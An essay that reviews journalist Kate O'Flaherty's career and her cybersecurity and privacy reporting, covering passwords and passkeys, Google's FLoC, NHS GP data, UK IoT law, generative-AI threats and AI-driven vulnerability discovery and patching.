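# Kate O'Flaherty, cybersecurity and privacy journalist

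## Who Kate O'Flaherty is and how she entered technology journalism

Kate O'Flaherty is a freelance journalist based in Britain who writes about cybersecurity and privacy. She came to the subject from the mobile phone industry's trade press. Since then she has written mostly for information technology and security publications, first about device security and the personal data that companies collect, and more recently about the security risks of AI, including deepfakes and the misuse of generative AI.

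Two short biographies of Kate O'Flaherty differ slightly on where she has published and what she covers. ITPro's *Kate O'Flaherty*, an author page on a business technology site, lists Wired, Forbes, the Guardian, the Observer, Infosecurity Magazine and the Times among the outlets that have published her. TechTarget's *Kate O'Flaherty* lists Wired, the Times, the Guardian and The Economist, but not Forbes or the Observer. Both biographies include cyber warfare and critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, among her specialisms. ITPro adds application security and the regulation of data collection by firms like Facebook and Google. TechTarget omits privacy and adds the business problems of chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security.

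The two lists of outlets are compatible, since both are introduced as examples and a freelancer's biography tends to suit the site that prints it. TechTarget credits her with over a decade of experience, while Babel PR's *Kate O'Flaherty, freelance journalist, cybersecurity*, a podcast page from a public relations agency, credits her with almost 20 years. Neither page has a date, so both figures may be right. Babel PR's description is also the only one to call her an editor and copywriter as well as a journalist.

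A staff journalist is a salaried employee of one publication, and its editors direct the work. A freelancer sells articles, or sometimes days of work, to several publications, and usually has to come up with the ideas. An outlet's name in O'Flaherty's biography therefore means that the outlet has published her, not necessarily that it has employed her. Forbes also has "Forbes contributors", who publish on its website without being on staff. ITPro names Forbes but gives her no title there.

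Infosecurity Magazine's *Kate O'Flaherty* gives her title as "News Writer", and the articles listed beneath it show how mixed freelance work can be. She wrote three short news reports on 13 July 2022 and three more on 20 July. She also wrote features, which are longer articles that explain a subject, usually through interviews.

### Mobile Magazine and the O2 and Vodafone story

O'Flaherty described the early years of her career in *Freelance Journalist Interview with Kate O'Flaherty*, published by ResponseSource, which runs a database of media contacts. The interview is undated, but it very probably took place in the last weeks of 2012. O'Flaherty said that the iPhone 5 didn't appeal to her and that she would like an iPad Mini for Christmas, and Apple launched both products that autumn. She had been fully freelance for three months, so she must have made the change in late summer or early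 autumn.

Security was then one of several subjects she covered. She told ResponseSource that she wrote mainly about business and consumer technology, "including mobile and cyber security", with some science and broadcasting. Her outlets included The Inquirer, V3.co.uk, Government IT magazine, Marketing Week and Wireless Magazine, and she had just written a feature for Popular Science UK on whether people might one day extend their lives or even become immortal. The people in technology she most wanted to interview were Jonathan Ive, then Apple's chief designer, Warren East, then head of the chip designer ARM, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, none of whom was a security specialist.

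The other work she remembered best was from her time as deputy editor of Mobile Magazine, when she said she broke the story of the O2 and Vodafone network-sharing deal. She called it "pretty significant in the industry". O2 and Vodafone made two such deals, in 2009 and 2012, and she didn't say which she meant.

The 2009 deal is the better fit. justamp's *O2 and Vodafone confirm network share* (2009), a news item on a blog, credits Mobile with revealing the partnership at the start of March. The two operators planned to share network assets across Europe. In Britain they would build new sites together and consolidate their existing 2G and 3G sites, while in Ireland each would open all its sites to the other. They expected to save hundreds of millions of pounds over ten years.

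On 13 March, *O2 and Vodafone Moot Network Sharing Deal* (MarkJ, 2009) was still reporting, based on a Guardian article, that the companies might reach an agreement within weeks, so Mobile does seem to have had the story early. T-Mobile and Three already had a sharing scheme, which Orange had reportedly asked to join. MarkJ explained that the O2 and Vodafone deal mattered to people outside the industry because, if both arrangements went ahead, Britain could end up with only two major networks behind its five operators.

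The 2012 deal went further. On 7 June, Vodafone (2012) and Telefónica UK, the company behind O2, announced that they would pool their masts and other basic infrastructure in a 50/50 joint venture, creating a single grid of 18,500 sites. Each operator would have over 40% more sites than before, so neither can previously have had more than about 13,200. They would keep their radio spectrum, customer data and core networks separate and continue to compete for customers. ISPreview's *Vodafone and O2 Given Green Light to Merge UK 3G and 4G* (2012) reported the plan's clearance on 2 October, not long before O'Flaherty's interview.

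O'Flaherty probably meant the 2009 deal, because there is a record of Mobile reporting that one first. The timing also fits the later deal, since she may well have still been at the magazine in June 2012. The 2012 agreement built on an existing partnership called Cornerstone, through which the companies had decided in 2009 to share infrastructure, according to Connectivity Business. The record of the 2009 scoop credits the magazine without naming a reporter, so the only evidence of O'Flaherty's part in it is her own account.

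### How she found stories

O'Flaherty said her routine was mostly reading, including all the magazines in her field, news websites every day, and social networks such as Twitter. She told ResponseSource that she usually went on Twitter for a break from work, though she also followed breaking news and talked to other journalists there. She found press events good for networking, but not much use if they gave her nothing to write about.

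O'Flaherty was unenthusiastic about PR. In her experience, PR people often pitched stories that suited their clients rather than journalists, and some didn't tailor their pitches to the recipient. If they offered her an interview, she wanted it to be with a big name.

O'Flaherty said "maybe about 30%" of press releases gave her ideas. She picked out anything about government reports, announcements from regulators such as Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator) and big career moves in the technology sector. The figure is a rough guess, and a release that gave her an idea may not have led to an article.

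The taste for official documents makes sense in someone who had covered the mobile industry. Vodafone acknowledged that the 2012 network plan depended on talks with Ofcom, which had proposed that one of the new 4G licences require its holder to reach 98% of the population indoors by 2017. A rule like that determines where operators invest, regardless of what is being pitched to journalists. A cybersecurity reporter with the same habit would now follow the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, which didn't open until 2016.

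### Guides for small businesses at TechRadar

By the summer of 2013 O'Flaherty was writing regularly for TechRadar, a technology site. It lists 23 of her articles from 2 July 2013 to 12 April 2014, most of them practical guides for small and mid-sized businesses. Their topics vary widely and include whether an Xbox One is a good business investment. Four are directly about security and one is about personal data.

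Two other subjects on the list now look like security stories. In January 2014 she wrote about the internet of things (IoT), everyday devices such as cameras and speakers that connect to the internet. They appealed to small firms as a way to be more efficient and save cash. In April she covered the end of Microsoft's support for Windows XP. That is a problem of patch management (deciding which software fixes to install, in what order and how quickly) because the maker of an unsupported system normally stops issuing fixes for it.

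TechRadar's *Why passwords just don't cut it anymore*, from March 2014, is a good example of the security guides. It starts with phishing, in which messages pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. An attacker tricks one employee into giving up a password. Small firms often use the same password for several accounts, so the attacker can get into all of them. A more complex password doesn't solve this, since an employee can hand it over as easily as a simple one.

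O'Flaherty recommended adding layers of security, including staff training and one-time passwords from a key-fob device. She also passed on a suggestion from Jeremy Bergsman of the advisory firm CEB that companies appoint a "hunter", someone who looks for strange behaviour on the network without waiting for an alert. The advice is sensible, although hunters were catching on in financial services and pharmaceuticals, industries with more money than the article's readers. Bergsman thought a small business could outsource the job.

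Three of the four people she quoted worked for companies that sold security products. One was the sales director of OneLogin, and the article later mentions OneLogin's service for managing logins. This is uncomfortably close to the client-driven story she had complained about to ResponseSource. TechRadar's *Security-as-a-service*, a guide to outsourcing from September 2013, has a similar problem. It advises firms without in-house skills that they will usually do better with an outside provider, and several of the people quoted worked for such providers. It also draws on an analyst, Clive Longbottom of Quocirca, and on a warning from Ash Patel of Insight UK that no product is completely secure. Trade-press features rely on suppliers a good deal because they often know the subject and are happy to talk. I don't hold that against the general advice in these guides, but I would treat the product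 recommendations with more caution.

TechRadar's *Are biometrics the future for mobile authentication?*, from February 2014, devotes more space to sceptics. Apple had recently put a fingerprint reader in the iPhone 5s, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, said it had defeated the reader with a latex copy of a fingerprint. The group objected that people leave their fingerprints everywhere. Jon Inns of the security company Accumuli objected that the phone still had a PIN behind the fingerprint, so a kind of password still protected the data. O'Flaherty concluded that businesses would use biometrics as one layer among several. She wrote about life without passwords again in a 2020 feature for Infosecurity Magazine.

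Her early articles approach privacy from two sides. *How to secure your network from the inside*, published by TechRadar in October 2013, is written for employers. In it she recommended antivirus software and tools that monitor what staff do on the network, partly to prevent attacks and partly because the tools can expose employees who "aren't pulling their weight". She also advised employers to write a clear policy and tell staff about the monitoring, and warned that too much of it would hurt morale. Daniel Foster, a director of the small firm 34SP, told her that his company looked at how much time staff spent on emails but did not look at the contents.

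Three months later, in TechRadar's *Collecting your data*, she took the side of the person being observed. The article is about OpenPDS, MIT Media Lab software that keeps each person's data in a store that person controls. Apps normally copy the data to their own servers. With OpenPDS, the app sends code to the store, where it runs on the data and returns only the answer. An app that needed to know whether someone was in London, for example, could get a yes or no without a record of everywhere that person had been.

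OpenPDS goes to this trouble because removing names from location data doesn't make it anonymous. Its founder, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, told O'Flaherty that his team could identify a user from only four data points because people's movements are so distinctive. He didn't want companies to stop collecting data, and the project's partners included Telefónica, O2's parent company. O'Flaherty explains a real problem clearly, but she quotes only de Montjoye, and nobody from outside the project assesses whether app makers would accept so much less data.

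TechRadar labels three of the 23 articles as sponsored, which ordinarily means that a company has paid for them. They are *Cloud applications for small businesses*, *Managing a remote workforce* and *Using Android tablets in your business*, all from October and November 2013. None names a sponsor in its text or quotes an expert. The security advice for remote workers is basic and sound, recommending staff training, antivirus software and a firewall. The Android article is closer to a sales pitch. It mentions that people once thought Android less secure than its rivals, then covers remote wiping, the separation of work and personal data, and military use, without discussing any remaining risk. Because it is commercial writing, it is poor evidence of what O'Flaherty thought about Android security. Freelancers often earn money from such work, and it fits Babel PR's description of her as a copywriter.

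She continued to write about mobile technology for some years. Her author page at Land Mobile, a publication about wireless communications for businesses, lists eight articles from April 2016 to December 2019. Topics include two-way radio for shops and hotels, mobile working, and how to buy software for managing company phones. Two of the articles, from November 2017 and December 2019, are about cybersecurity.

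## Her reporting on device security and privacy, 2019 to 2024

The earliest articles on Infosecurity Magazine's list of O'Flaherty's work are two news reports from a security conference in June 2019. One was about DNS rebinding, which lets a malicious web page reach devices on the visitor's home network. According to its headline, billions of IoT devices were at risk. Most of her later articles there and at ITPro were features. In these, she tends to explain a product or proposal, quote five to seven specialists on it and save her own verdict for the end.

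### Google's replacement for cookies

A third-party cookie is a small file that a company, often an advertiser, leaves in someone's browser through other companies' websites to track that person from site to site. Firefox blocked these cookies in 2019 and Safari in 2020, and Google said Chrome would do the same by 2022. Google makes its money from advertising, so it needed another way to target people, and it proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC.

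In *Google's FLoC* (2021), a feature for Infosecurity Magazine, O'Flaherty explained that Chrome would put people with similar browsing habits into "cohorts" of thousands. Each person's browsing history would stay on their device, and websites would see only the cohort's ID. Google said it would remove cohorts that too closely matched sensitive characteristics such as race or sexuality.

Kai Koppoe, a law student at Fordham, raised the most specific objections. If someone visits a site and then signs in, the site can connect the cohort ID to a name and learn something about what that person does elsewhere online. Koppoe also saw a problem with Google's promise about sensitive groups. Google would need access to the information it was trying to protect in order to know, for example, that a cohort consisted largely of people with one illness. Sean Wright of the security company Immersive Labs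 argued that people in a crowd can be identified once an observer has a few more facts about them. De Montjoye had told O'Flaherty much the same about location data seven years earlier.

According to O'Flaherty, critics thought FLoC was "no better than the technology it replaces". She quoted Karen Gullo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who said it "just replaces one type of tracking with another". EFF's *Google's FLoC Is a Terrible Idea* (2021) made a better and more careful argument than Gullo's short quote. It accepted that FLoC would avoid the privacy risks of third-party cookies, but argued that it would create new ones and might worsen discrimination and predatory advertising. O'Flaherty's feature did not mention this concession.

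The feature is also a little confusing about opting out. O'Flaherty wrote that FLoC couldn't be switched off, then added that Google was leaving people who blocked third-party cookies out of the trial, so there was an indirect way to avoid it. Britain wasn't in the trial, and Emily Overton of the consultancy RMGirl couldn't see how FLoC would ever launch there, since UK law would require people's consent.

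O'Flaherty predicted that FLoC would probably roll out "at least in some form" unless users abandoned Chrome en masse. Rival browsers planned to block it, but she thought that might not matter much when Chrome had around 70% of the market. She was half right, as Google replaced FLoC in 2022 with a system called Topics. The lawyer Alex Dixie, in *Google has announced FLoC 2.0*, described Topics as a significantly different approach to the same privacy goal. The academic paper *Culling the FLoC* disputes Google's claims that Topics and a companion system, FLEDGE, are both private and as effective as the old kind of targeting.

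### The plan to collect GP records

O'Flaherty's *Protecting Healthcare Data* (August 2021) is about General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan by NHS Digital, then the health service's data body in England. NHS Digital would upload a decade's worth of patient information from GP surgeries to a government database and keep adding to it in near real time. The records would cover symptoms, test results and diagnoses, including mental and sexual health, along with ethnicity and sexual orientation. NHS Digital would include patients unless they opted out.

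NHS Digital intended to pseudonymise the data by leaving out names and addresses and replacing the postcode with a random code. The data would not be anonymous, because the NHS could reverse the process and said it would do so where it had a valid legal reason. David Emm, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, asked whether someone else could reverse it too.

Neil Bhatia, a GP and data protection officer, supplied most of the objections. Patients had to find out about the plan, work out how to opt out and then do so. They couldn't agree to research in general while refusing to let Google have their information. If they opted out after September, NHS Digital would stop collecting new data about them but keep what it already had. Bhatia also worried that patients would start lying to their doctors about things like drinking or domestic violence, which would harm both their care and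 the database. Phil Booth of the campaign group medConfidential complained that NHS Digital talked about research and planning but not about commercial use.

O'Flaherty covered the other side fairly. Sarah Shenow of MQ Mental Health Research pointed out that highly educated people are more likely to give explicit consent, so relying on it can bias research. Julian Hayes, a solicitor, thought data protection law allowed the plan in principle. But he questioned whether it was necessary when researchers could use trusted research environments, secure systems where they can analyse data without taking copies away.

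Hayes's point is probably the most useful in the article, because it suggests a way to do the research without giving records to so many organisations. The idea is similar to OpenPDS, which O'Flaherty had covered for TechRadar, since both keep the data where it is and share only the results.

She concluded that the plan had shown how hard it is to strike the right balance, and that many experts thought it had to change before it went ahead. She also wrote that "no one is against sharing this data when used for the right purposes". That is true, but Booth and NHS Digital disagreed about what the right purposes were. She reported that opposition from GPs and privacy advocates had delayed the plan until September 2021. The plan did not go ahead that month.

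### The connected-devices bill

The British government responded to insecure IoT devices with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill. O'Flaherty covered the bill for ITPro in a feature headlined "The UK's IoT proposals are riddled with 'astonishing' gaps". According to the feature's summary, experts agreed that the bill didn't go far enough. The quotation marks suggest that "astonishing" was an interviewee's word, not hers.

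Which?'s *UK government announces crackdown on insecure products* (2021) listed smartphones, smart TVs, security cameras and baby monitors among the products the bill covered. The bill exempted laptops and desktop computers, on the grounds that they had other protection against malware. It also exempted connected cars, smart meters and medical devices. It left out second-hand devices, although ministers could add them later.

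The bill became law, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. O'Flaherty returned to the subject that July in *Can the PSTI Act Resolve the IoT Security Nightmare?* (2024), a feature for the website Assured. Manufacturers now had to do three things:

- stop using default passwords, which attackers can often find online
- provide a contact for people who discover security flaws
- state the minimum time for which a device will receive security updates.

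The password rule addresses a real weakness. O'Flaherty recalled the Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked IoT devices that attackers used to flood the internet company Dyn with traffic, cutting many people off from popular services. The update rule requires manufacturers to say how long support will last but sets no minimum. Iain Davidson of the connectivity company Wireless Logic told her that someone also has to install the updates.

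Emm objected that the Act enforced only three of the 13 recommendations in the government's 2018 code of practice. The code's history supports him. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*, lawmakers said the voluntary guidelines had failed to improve security significantly. It is hard to see why the other ten recommendations would work better if they remained voluntary. (That article includes connected cars among the products the new rules would affect, although Which? had listed them as exempt from the bill.)

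O'Flaherty called the Act "a positive step forward" but thought industry and government would need to do more. She also reported that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which she had covered for ITPro, would go further and include industrial control systems.

The British rules do at least carry serious penalties. The law firm Baker McKenzie put the possible fines in 2025 at £10 million or 4% of global revenue, far more than companies generally face for breaking UK product safety rules. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. A UK Parliament committee asked the government to deal with remaining gaps, including workplace devices, and to ensure the regulator was effective. The workplace gap matters to most of O'Flaherty's readers, who tend to be responsible for a company's equipment.

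### Infrastructure, hostile states and the industry itself

O'Flaherty wrote about attacks on critical national infrastructure for Infosecurity Magazine in July 2021, and later for ITPro in a feature about new strains of malware. She also asked in three ITPro articles whether businesses should worry about Russian, Chinese and North Korean attacks. The summary of the article on China mentions espionage and intellectual property theft. The question in the headlines is sensible for a business site, since a threat to a government may not be a threat to an ordinary firm.

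Two of her other ITPro features deal with a planned UN cybercrime treaty and sexual harassment in cybersecurity more than with how to protect a company. The treaty "could be a privacy disaster", according to the first feature's headline, and its summary cites experts who doubt it would benefit businesses. The second asks why sexual harassment is so common in the industry. According to its summary, the behaviour ranges from unsolicited explicit images to physical assault, and women get little support from employers. This feature stands out because most of her interviewees come from the industry whose conduct it examines.

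### From passwords to passkeys

In *A Password-Less Future* (2020), O'Flaherty asked Infosecurity Magazine's readers whether they were ready to do without passwords. In 2014 she had advised TechRadar's readers to add more layers of security to their passwords.

Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, told her that passwords were a flawed approach because a server has to store something to check them against, and someone will eventually steal it. He wanted people to prove who they were to a device they already carried, for example with a fingerprint or face scan.

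Others weren't sure that biometrics were the answer. Emm pointed out that people can't change their fingerprints after a breach, though he accepted that this mattered less with Apple's Touch ID, which doesn't send the fingerprint off the device. Gemma Moore of the security company Cyberis considered password-less systems "orders of magnitude better", but noted that some still relied on a PIN, which people might forget or make too predictable. Jon Inns had raised a similar point about the iPhone's PIN in 2014. An attacker who guesses the PIN normally needs the device as well, so the objection isn't decisive.

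The article included some ambitious forecasts. The research firm Gartner expected 60% of large companies and 90% of mid-sized ones to use password-less methods in more than half of cases by 2022. Alex Schlager of Verizon Business thought passwords could disappear within three to four years. Shikiar was more cautious, although he had good reason to be optimistic, and predicted only that most leading consumer services would offer a password-less option within five years. O'Flaherty wrote that "the reality isn't so simple" because many firms had old systems that depended on passwords.

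She returned to the subject for ITPro, apparently in late 2023, when Google had just made passkeys the default for personal accounts. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that one account. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays secret. To log in, the person unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign a message from the website. The website checks the signature with the public key.

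This deals with both of the main problems in O'Flaherty's earlier articles. A phishing email can't trick employees into typing out a private key they have never seen, and a thief who breaks into the website's server finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

O'Flaherty's *What do passkeys mean for your business?* reported that companies had practical reasons to hesitate over adopting passkeys. Mark Taylor of the IT company Chorus said that Microsoft Entra ID, which many businesses use to manage staff logins, didn't yet support passkeys easily. Emm cited a directory that listed just over 70 sites with passkey support. Copying passkeys between a person's devices through a cloud service is convenient if someone loses a phone, but Pedro Martinez of Thales said banks, hospitals and governments might see it as a security risk. For firms that don't allow such copying, Shikiar suggested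 security keys, which hold the passkey on a single device.

Shikiar was much more confident than the others. He cited a survey by FIDO and the password manager company LastPass in which nine out of ten IT leaders expected passwords to account for less than a quarter of their logins within five years. Both organisations had an interest in that result. O'Flaherty advised many firms to "wait a bit longer" and try passkeys on personal accounts first. This was reasonable advice because so few sites supported passkeys and Microsoft's system wasn't ready, though it was bound to become outdated quickly.

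The NCSC now recommends passkeys over passwords wherever they are available, according to *Passkeys vs Passwords*, a blog post by the IT firm Dragon Digital. Passwords have nevertheless outlasted Schlager's forecast. *Passwordless Authentication*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT, attributes 81% of data breaches to weak or compromised passwords. It also reports that 92% of enterprises are attracted to going passwordless, though that doesn't mean they have done so.

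## How AI entered her security reporting, 2022 to 2026

O'Flaherty first wrote about AI for ITPro as a tool for defenders. *How to use machine learning and AI in cyber security* explains that machine learning software can study the traffic on a company's network, learn what is normal and flag anything unusual. A human analyst usually decides what to do next, though some systems can restrict a user's access automatically.

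The first version of the feature probably dates from early 2018 or before. It describes Steven Murdoch as a security architect at the VASCO Innovation Centre, and VASCO renamed itself OneSpan in 2018. ITPro's list of her work places the feature beside articles from about 2022, but the label there is "last updated", so 2022 is probably the date of an update. A note under the text credits her with the original and mentions several later updates, so some of the text may not be hers. A passage about Darktrace's partnership with Microsoft must be a later addition, since the companies announced the partnership in 2021.

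Jamal Elmellas of Auriga Consulting said that if someone logs in at 08:55 every day, for example, the technology will treat a login at 01:00 as suspicious. Stuart Laidlaw of Cyberlytic wanted software to do the first sorting of alerts because analysts were "swamped". Dave Palmer of Darktrace also thought the technology would help security teams prioritise, and said people would still make the decisions about risk. Laidlaw and Palmer both worked for companies that sold machine learning products.

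Charl van der Walt of SecureData was more doubtful. He said attackers keep changing their methods, so it is hard to find good examples for training the software. Yifeng Zeng of Teesside University asked how a system trained on previous attacks would deal with new ones. Elmellas's example partly answers this, because software trained on someone's usual behaviour can detect an attack without earlier examples of it. But it will miss an intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee and raise a false alarm when an employee works late.

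Van der Walt also suggested using machine learning to deceive attackers with fake files and systems that waste their time. O'Flaherty concluded in the article that machine learning should be one part of a company's defences, much as she had concluded about fingerprint readers in 2014.

### Six threats from generative AI

By 2023 she was writing about what attackers could do with AI. ITPro published her *Six generative AI cyber security threats and how to mitigate them* soon after Google launched its chatbot Bard. O'Flaherty sorted the threats by what the AI produces: text, video, audio, images, code, or a combination of these. She quoted six people, four of them from companies that sell security products or services.

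She started with text, quoting Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, who said AI could write highly personalised emails for "spear phishing at scale". Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, and it used to be slow because the attacker had to research each victim and write each message. Josh Zaretsky of the consulting firm Altman Solon added that the same models could produce disinformation about a company or an individual. Matt Aldridge of OpenText thought attackers might eventually use chatbots to target companies automatically through the chat services on their websites.

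Most of the warnings about fake media came from Adam Blake, the founder of ThreatSpike Labs. He said an attacker could fake a video of a chief executive telling employees to transfer money, or a phone call that seemed to come from a bank. An attacker could also use a fake image of an executive behaving badly for blackmail. Zaretsky added that fake video could get past facial recognition.

O'Flaherty cited VALL-E, a Microsoft model that could imitate someone's voice, including its tone and emotion, from a short recording. Aldridge said audio fakes were already "a reality". Most of the other warnings were about what attackers could do, or might do later.

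Aldridge also thought generative AI would let less experienced attackers create advanced malware and help them hide it inside a program that otherwise looked harmless. Blake described a combined attack, in which an email, a video and an audio clip all support the same false request. This is probably the most worrying threat on the list for an ordinary business, because an employee who doubts an email may feel reassured by a voice or a face. The attack is less likely to work if the employee calls the supposed sender on a number the company already has.

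Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said no known tools could identify attacks made with generative AI, because these attacks are designed to seem human. Maher Yamout of Kaspersky recommended strict authentication, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Sherrets wanted companies to train staff in the latest methods of attack, and O'Flaherty reported that experts agreed training was key.

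Multi-factor authentication is good advice against the phishing emails because a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. It does little against Blake's fake chief executive, because the person tricked into making the payment is an employee authorized to make it. Training can help there if it teaches people to check unusual requests. Teaching them to look for clumsy writing would be less useful, since AI can write fluently.

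Sherrets also warned that companies could harm themselves by adopting AI without considering safety and security. O'Flaherty did not follow this up with questions about privacy, such as what happens to the personal data that employees type into a chatbot. This is a little surprising after her features on browser tracking and GP records.

### The DeepLocker mistake

The article gets several facts wrong about DeepLocker, its one named example of AI malware. O'Flaherty wrote that researchers discovered it in 2020 and that it used generative AI to disguise itself. In fact, IBM researchers built DeepLocker as a demonstration and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018.

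DeepLocker hid malware inside an ordinary video-conferencing program. A neural network checked for the intended victim, for example by recognising a face, and unlocked the malware only when it found a match. This made it very hard for anyone examining the program to tell what the malware would do, or to whom. The network recognised targets and did not generate text, images or code, so DeepLocker, unlike ChatGPT, was not generative AI.

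The mistake matters because O'Flaherty used DeepLocker to support her statement that generative AI makes malware easier to create. Without that example, the article has no real case of AI-written malware. Aldridge's warning about code may still have been right, but in 2023 it was a prediction.

### Text first, video later

In ITPro's list, O'Flaherty reported that experts expected text-based attacks to have the most impact in the near future, because text models were the most mature. She placed video deepfakes "further down the line".

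The forecast about text has held up reasonably well. In *NCSC annual review*, Constantin (2026) reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways, including phishing. Video deepfakes were not a category of their own. But the figure doesn't show how many of the phishing messages came from AI or used a cloned voice. Attackers also combine text with deepfakes. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages.

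Video deepfakes arrived sooner than O'Flaherty's phrase "further down the line" suggested. In early 2024, less than a year after she wrote it, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues, including the chief financial officer. Blake had described a very similar attack to her in 2023. One large theft doesn't make video a common method, so she may still have had the order right.

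By 2026, AI models had become very good at finding flaws in other people's code, which made patch management much more important. The list had covered attackers using AI to write code, but it had mostly left out this more urgent problem.

### AI and the growing number of patches

O'Flaherty had covered patch management in an earlier ITPro feature, *How AI is changing patch management*, probably from the second half of 2023. Companies were struggling to keep up with the number of fixes. They couldn't install everything at once because a patch can repair one thing and break another, so staff had to test patches first on important systems.

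Jeff Schwartzentruber of eSentire explained how machine learning could help with patching. Many companies rank flaws by their CVSS score, a standard measure of severity, but a severe flaw on a computer that nobody can reach from outside may matter less than a moderate one on a public website. Software can weigh several such factors and recommend a patching schedule for each company. It can also automate some of the testing, monitor for problems after a patch is installed and support rolling back automatically to the earlier version.

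Chris Goettl of Ivanti expected future systems to predict which flaws attackers would exploit next. Hasit Trivedi of Tech Mahindra said AI could already help detect vulnerabilities "even before they are reported". He thought software was beginning to patch itself, which would remove the need for a central patching process. Dan Smale of Fasthosts ProActive warned that AI's predictions aren't always accurate and said companies had to balance keeping up against "applying AI too quickly and getting it wrong".

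Smale's caution was sensible, but nobody O'Flaherty quoted raised the larger concern that attackers could also use the ability to find flaws early. She presented it as a benefit to defenders.

Her 2026 ITPro article *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* dealt with this directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout said no model had completed it before Mythos.

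Ferguson said defenders used to assume they had some time to assess and patch a flaw before attackers could exploit it widely. That assumption had been weakening for years, and AI weakened it much further. O'Flaherty also cited a Verizon report in which exploiting software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the leading way into a victim's systems. This was a significant change because her TechRadar guides and much of her later work had concentrated on passwords.

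In *Harnessing AI for Patch Prioritization and Zero Day Response*, Allani (2026) counted 48,185 new entries in 2025 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws. That was 20.6% more than in 2024. O'Flaherty reported that in 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned UK organisations to prepare for a surge in updates as AI tools found more flaws. That November, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, as saying that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

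Many of the newly recorded flaws had presumably been there for years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has got worse. Software makers can't fix flaws until someone finds them, but each customer then has to install the fix. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you prepared for the patch wave?* (2026) used the term "patch wave" for the resulting flood of updates. Daniel Bechenea of Pentest-Tools told O'Flaherty that faster work by software makers doesn't make their customers faster.

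Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys told her the only answer was "hyper-prioritization", with companies fixing at least the bulk of the important flaws "at machine speed". Prioritizing is easy to defend, because attackers exploit only a small minority of recorded flaws. In November 2026, according to Martin, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws found. A company that could identify the dangerous flaws in advance would have a manageable job, but nobody can do so reliably.

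Patching at machine speed is harder because patches still sometimes break things. Ferguson thought AI could help sort flaws and test patches "inside governed boundaries", but he didn't think a company could solve the problem by buying a tool. It first needed an accurate list of its equipment and software, someone responsible for each system and an agreed way to approve urgent updates. For a company without such a list, this advice is much more useful than Trivedi's self-patching software.

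### The NCSC's 2026 review

O'Flaherty returned to old security failings on 25 November 2026 in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, a feature about the NCSC's annual review. The agency had published the review on 3 November, and ITPro ran a news report the same day. Her feature was longer than the news report and was written for executives responsible for their companies' security.

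She reported the NCSC's view that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale". But Horne blamed "years of technical debt" (old or badly maintained systems that organisations had put off fixing) and a failure to adopt even basic protections, rather than AI itself. The experts in O'Flaherty's feature agreed that businesses were finding it harder to get away with such weaknesses.

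Martin reported that Horne's examples at the launch included organisations that kept using systems after support ended, or delayed upgrades to save money. O'Flaherty had covered the same problem in 2014, when Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP. The NCSC said that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

The NCSC's incident figures support Horne up to a point. According to Constantin, the four common ways into large organisations were phishing, exploiting public-facing applications, misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote services. None of these is new. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicted that AI would probably make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

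However, the earlier ITPro report, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026), noted the agency's concern that organisations running critical infrastructure had given attackers more to attack by using AI themselves. That is a new weakness, even if old habits make it worse. Horne said the danger was not that AI had invented new ways to attack, whereas Ferguson had told O'Flaherty earlier in the year to expect attacks "no human adversary would have designed". The record so far supports Horne, but Ferguson was making a prediction, and an agency that promotes basic security has some reason to emphasise basic failings.

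The NCSC's (2026) review covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in that time. NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) draws lessons from the 337 incidents that needed the agency's support, and the agency rated 80 of these as nationally significant. The year before, it received 1,727 reports, supported 429 cases and rated 204 as nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

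So the number of the most serious incidents fell by more than 60% while AI was getting much better at finding flaws. Horne could still be right, because he was warning about the months ahead and the count can change a lot from year to year. It had more than doubled the previous year, from 89. But his "unprecedented rise" was a forecast, and no one would have expected it from the annual figures alone.

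The NCSC expected defenders to keep an underlying advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. A government trial, Project DROMOS, had already used AI to find hundreds of possible security problems, some critical, in live government systems. Bechenea's objection applies here too, since someone in government still has to fix the problems.
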